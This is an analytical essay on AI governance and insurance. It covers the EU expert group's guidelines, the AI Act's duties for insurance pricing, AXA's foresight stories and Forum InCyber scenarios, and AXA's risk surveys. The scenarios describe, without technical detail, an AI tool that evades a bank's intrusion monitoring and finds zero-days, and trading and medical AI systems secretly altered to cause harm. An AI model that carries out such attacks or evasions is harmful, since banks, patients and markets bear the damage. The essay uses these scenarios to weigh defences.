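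Breton defended the membership by saying that the group had to cover research, business, law and other subjects, and needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. Köszegi argued in early 2019 that a problem as complex as AI needs a group that can consider many perspectives and resolve conflicts of interest, even if the discussions are "intense, difficult and at times emotional". Members had agreed at their first meeting that the guidelines must be practical enough for industry and citizens to accept.

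This is a good defence of the seven requirements, since someone who has worked with insurance data is more likely to know that a step count can go wrong, and AXA's principles suggest that companies found the list usable. But it does little to justify dropping the red lines. Companies can explain what a ban would cost them, but this gives them no special authority to decide whether a state should score its citizens.

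At least one of the red lines survived in the group's recommendations of June 2019, which called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals with AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring, and this ban has applied since February 2025. The Act does not cover military autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI systems used only for military purposes.

### What became binding for insurers

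The AI Act's preamble cites the group's seven requirements, but only as non-binding principles. The Act's binding rules depend on how a system is used. They impose strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The algorithm in the example above would therefore be high-risk.

Several of the requirements have become legal duties for high-risk systems. The developer, or the insurer if it builds its own algorithm, must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that humans can oversee it. Before using a high-risk pricing system, an insurer must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A customer can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms her. The requirement on environmental well-being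 remains largely voluntary.

The Act still does not specify which of the two fair prices insurers must use. An insurer that charges customers with a chronic illness €3,000 may comply with the Act if its data are sound and its oversight works, though another law could forbid the price. Insurers do much of the practical work through internal rules. AXA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, for example, describes a compliance policy that sets minimum requirements for meeting the Act across the group.

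The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. Whether health insurers already had these duties in late 2026 depends on whether the Parliament and the member states adopted the delay in time.

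## Scenarios of AI attacks, and AXA's ranking of AI as a risk

By September 2021 Wendling was AXA's group head of security strategy and awareness. The expert group had written its guidelines for companies that wanted to use AI properly, but a security team also has to prepare for criminals.

### The bank robbery of June 2028

That month Wendling, Cousin and Ducos published four short stories about digital disasters in *Anticipating the Future of Cyber-attacks* (2021). Mathieu Cousin led AXA's work on anticipating threats, and Lou-Anne Ducos was a student intern in the same team. Each story has an invented headline, a date and a main character called "you". A passage headed "In real life" then describes what was already happening in 2021 and recommends precautions.

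Three of the stories have little to do with AI. In one, criminals falsely claim to have hacked a company during a merger, and its share price falls even though it truthfully denies the hack. In another, fires and a hurricane destroy data centres, and doctors lose access to their patients' records. In the third, a rival copies a carmaker's secret designs, probably because a government used a quantum computer to decrypt stolen files.

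The AI story is dated 21 June 2028. After an economic crisis, "you" need money for your family, and a friend offers you a job attacking wealthy companies. You know nothing about computer science and don't need to. Contacts on the dark web have supplied the tools. You work in a team of 30, each with a speciality, and most days you go home early. Today's target is a bank. Your AI tool gets past the software that monitors the bank's computers for intrusions. It then finds "zero-days", security flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, and lets you choose which to use. You end up with five. The gang steals data, which it can resell or use in further attacks, although the story's headline describes a robbery worth millions.

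Wendling and colleagues wrote that this could happen in the coming months and years. AI could help criminals design an attack, carry it out faster, imitate messages that the victim expects, and hide their activity. As precautions, they suggested using AI for defence too, scanning for one's own flaws, and sharing information about attacks within an industry. They set the story in June 2028 but gave no probability, so the date is not a forecast.

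Parts of the story are already in the news, with eighteen months still to go. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI models. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase from 2025 to AI.

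So Wendling and colleagues were right that AI would find unknown flaws in bulk and that criminals would automate their attacks with tools they got from other people. If anything, this happened earlier than they predicted.

The story is less accurate about the defence, because in it AI makes the bank's protection useless. The British agency said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Apart from an indirect reference in the precautions, the story also leaves out the people who use AI to find flaws and report them. Flaws get onto the public record because somebody reports them, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. A steady share can still mean more exploited flaws, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, about twice as many as the same share gives for 2025.

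The story's central claim is still open. An increase in attacks does not prove that the attackers are beginners, since skilled criminals also save time with AI. The records also do not show how many zero-days criminals are using now, because they leave out flaws that only the criminals know about.

### Four scenarios with two endings each

Wendling returned to the subject in March 2024, after leaving AXA for Pan-or-amiques. She and Adrian Taylor, founder of the foresight consultancy 4SING, wrote a set of scenarios for the Forum InCyber, a cybersecurity conference in Lille. Their sources included interviews with seven named people and a workshop at the French defence institute IHEDN, according to Forum InCyber's *Scénarios Prospectifs* (2024).

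According to Forum InCyber's *Ready for AI ?* (2024), the pair said that the point of foresight was to find the levers that people can act on now, not to imagine the future for amusement, often by scaring ourselves. In their view, nothing was worse than assuming that the future, particularly in AI, was predetermined.

Each 2021 scenario had a single, bad ending, followed by the precautions. In the 2024 scenarios, each attack could end well or badly depending on what people had prepared, so the audience could see where a precaution would have made a difference.

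"Systemic Crash" is set in December 2030. Europe regulates AI strictly, and most people accept it. Financial institutions that use AI to trade dominate the stock and commodity markets. Their systems search for news day and night and buy or sell before anyone else can react. A few large non-European companies control cybersecurity, and many institutions rely on the same supplier. Criminals can easily get malicious AI tools on the dark web.

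Several institutions then receive an alert that somebody has secretly altered their trading AI to set off a cascade of sales. If one system starts selling, the others will probably follow. The attackers threaten to crash the market unless they receive a ransom very soon. But nobody has detected any abnormal behaviour, so the threat may be a bluff.

In the bad ending, the systems get out of control and the markets collapse before a human can intervene. The media compare the crisis to 2008, and in the worst case people rush to withdraw their money. Afterwards the public distrusts every use of AI, including uses unrelated to the crash.

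In the good ending, each institution runs two AI systems in parallel, and a human must step in if the systems disagree significantly or behave unusually. An emergency stop can suspend all trading. The institutions' security teams pass alerts to each other quickly, and investigators can reconstruct what happened because the designers planned for it.

These precautions are sensible, but two AI systems are safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of getting into a given system. If the two systems have nothing in common, the chance of getting into both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If both rely on the same security supplier and the attacker gets in through that supplier, the chance is still 2%, fifty times higher. The two altered systems may then agree, so no alarm goes off. Given the scenario's starting point, an institution might gain more from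 changing one supplier than from buying a second AI.

The emergency stop protects against a real attack, but if every institution stops trading whenever somebody threatens an attack, a bluff is enough to close the market. The fake hack in the 2021 stories worked in much the same way, in that the damage came from people's reaction to it.

The other scenarios, all set around 2030, are:

- **"Democracy in peril?"** Extremists combine AI with data from household devices to work out nearly everyone's political leanings and send each person the message most likely to cause outrage. Better education, a European digital identity and watermarks that expose fakes could limit the damage.
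- **"The Fog of War 2.0".** Drones at Europe's border report hundreds of enemy drones approaching, and commanders have moments to decide whether to strike first. The swarm may be real, a simulation meant to provoke them, or a software fault.
- **"Body Hacking".** A medical chatbot recommends an overdose to a doctor just before its maker launches a takeover bid. The same company's AI runs heart regulators and brain implants, and nobody knows whether a rival has sabotaged it or it has simply made a mistake.

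In three of the four scenarios, people have to act before they know whether anyone has attacked them. Better detection would help, and so would rules that give people more time. One of the good endings of "The Fog of War 2.0" depends on diplomats agreeing on a "red line" against immediate automatic retaliation.

The French version has a fifth scenario, which the forum did not put to the vote. In it, AI balances Europe's electricity grid, and an attacker uses a software flaw to cut power to a city's traffic lights one day and to all the country's hospitals the next. In Forum InCyber's good ending, staff know how to run the grid by hand.

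### Levers and votes

At the end of the session the audience rated eight levers for their power to make good endings easier:

- an AI system for cyber-defence
- a digital identity with strict privacy rules
- an "off button" for AI
- many AI platforms instead of a few big ones
- several suppliers of cyber-defence
- a right to strike pre-emptively against a threat
- a parallel system that works without AI
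- cyber-diplomacy

The booklet doesn't score or rank the levers, but readers can compare them by trying each one in several of the scenarios.

The right to strike first works badly in these scenarios. In "The Fog of War 2.0", the bad ending begins when a first strike makes the enemy's drones retaliate automatically. The blackout scenario's good ending allows a cyber counter-attack, but the scenario leaves open who caused the outages, so the counter-attack might hit the wrong country. A parallel system without AI works better, because engineers can run a grid by hand and a doctor can check a dose in a reference book. It helps least against a drone swarm, where people may react too slowly.

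Neither the eight levers nor the longer French list of "pivots" mentions insurance or insurers, although Wendling had argued in 2017 that great innovations could not develop without insurance. The closest item is certification by trusted bodies. She may have left insurance out because the exercise was about security, or because Taylor and the forum also helped decide what to include.

The audience also voted on each scenario separately. It could class a scenario as an elephant in the room (likely and serious), a black swan (unlikely but serious), a fly (likely but minor) or a leafhopper (unlikely and minor), and then say whether it would end well or badly.

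The published percentages are wrong. Forum InCyber reports that 92% saw "Systemic Crash" as an elephant in the room, but the chart shows one group of 92 and another of 56, which add up to more than 100%. The numbers are almost certainly vote counts, and somebody added a percentage sign to the largest. The table gives each chart's largest number as a share of all the votes shown on that chart.

| Scenario | Most common class | Published share | Share of votes shown | Expected a good ending | Expected a bad ending |
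|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Crash | Elephant in the room | 92% | 53% (92 of 175) | 133 | 100 |
| Democracy in peril? | Black swan | 84% | 46% (84 of 184) | 36 | 155 |
| The Fog of War 2.0 | Elephant in the room | 51% | 31% (51 of 162) | 72 | 115 |
| Body Hacking | Black swan | 63% | 43% (63 of 146) | 100 | 60 |

The true shares may be even lower, because no chart shows a group smaller than two, so single votes probably went unlabelled. The correction matters most for "The Fog of War 2.0", where "51%" looks like a narrow majority but the real figure is less than a third. The columns on endings are based on the assumption that the numbers on each chart follow the order of its labels, with the good ending first. All four of those charts are headed "Systemic Crash", apparently by mistake.

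If the table is right, the audience was most pessimistic about democracy, with 81% expecting a bad ending. It was more hopeful about the financial crash and the hacked chatbots. Companies can partly prevent those with better engineering, while elections and border standoffs depend more on people who may not want to cooperate. The audience's reasons are unknown, and it is odd that so many called "Democracy in peril?" a black swan, because it begins with deepfakes that extremists had been making since 2023.

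A conference vote is weak evidence about the future. The audience had chosen to attend a cybersecurity event, and some of them probably sell the defences on the list of levers. They had also just heard a vivid story, and details make a story feel more likely even though each one makes it less probable. The number of votes on the endings fell from 233 for "Systemic Crash" to 160 for "Body Hacking", so the results may not come from the same group of people. The vote is more useful for getting an audience to think about levers.

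### AXA's yearly ranking

AXA's *Future Risks Report*, a yearly survey that ranks emerging risks, is based on answers from far more people. For the 2025 edition, the polling company Ipsos questioned 3,595 "experts" in 57 countries and 23,000 members of the public in 18 (AXA, 2025). Each person ranked their top five risks from a list of 25, based on potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earned five points, a second four, and so on down to one for the fifth.

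The expert ranking mostly reflects the concerns of AXA's own employees. In 2025, 82% of the experts worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and the rest came from its professional networks. The survey included all staff, not only those with expertise in specific areas, so "expert" is a loose term here.

Their worries about AI have grown quickly. AXA (2023) reported that AI and big data jumped from 14th place to fourth among experts in the first edition after the release of ChatGPT, and that 64% of experts said AI research should be halted. AXA (2024) called it "a close fourth" a year later, and it was fourth again in 2025. In October 2026 it reached first place, ahead of climate change, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). Among the public it rose from seventh to second. Of the experts who chose AI, only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, and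 in Europe only 3% did.

Some of AI's latest rise may come from a change in the questionnaire. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) ranks 20 risks instead of 25. The 2025 list had separate entries for the ethics of technology, autonomous systems and disruptive technologies. If AXA merged or removed any of these, people who used to choose them may have given their points to AI.

But the change is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because another insurer found a similar one. In Allianz's *Identifying the major business risks for 2026* (2026), AI climbed from tenth to second place, the biggest jump of the year. Nearly half of the respondents to Allianz's survey still thought AI brought their industry more benefits than risks, so a high rank does not mean people want less of it.

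AXA also asks how important insurers' role is in limiting future risks. In 2023, 93% of experts and 74% of the public considered it important or very important. In 2025, the figures were 89% and 72%. The 2026 edition reports that 68% of the public see a "key role" for insurance, but the wording differs, so this may not be a decline.

The experts' answer gives little independent support to the claim that insurers matter, because 82% of the experts in the 2025 survey were AXA employees. If all of those employees agreed, only 39% of the other experts would have had to agree for the total to reach 89% (7 of the remaining 18 percentage points). The public has less reason to flatter insurers, though an insurer paid for the survey.

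None of this is evidence of Wendling's views. She was AXA's head of foresight when the early editions appeared and may have contributed to them, but no credit to her or quotation from her has been found. AXA published the three latest editions after she had left. In the 2025 edition, the company's security chief, Arnaud Tanguy, argues that insurers can raise standards by encouraging clients to adopt precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Wendling's list of levers does not include this case for insurance.

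The survey compares AI with other risks and tracks how that comparison changes from year to year, which Wendling's scenarios cannot do. "Systemic Crash" gives a bank no reason to spend more on its trading AI than on protecting its offices from floods. From the ranking, the bank can at least learn that thousands of people in the risk business have become more worried about AI than about the climate, although the ranking measures their concern and not the probability of a loss.

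The bank could not use the ranking to decide how to respond, because "AI and big data" covers very different problems. In 2025 the experts who chose it were most worried about AI threatening human interests and rights (43%) and about systems that nobody can interpret (24%). The gang's attack in June 2028 could be classed under AI or under cyber risks, which the ranking lists separately. A scenario follows one chain of events closely enough to show where somebody could break it, for instance by choosing a different security supplier for the backup system.
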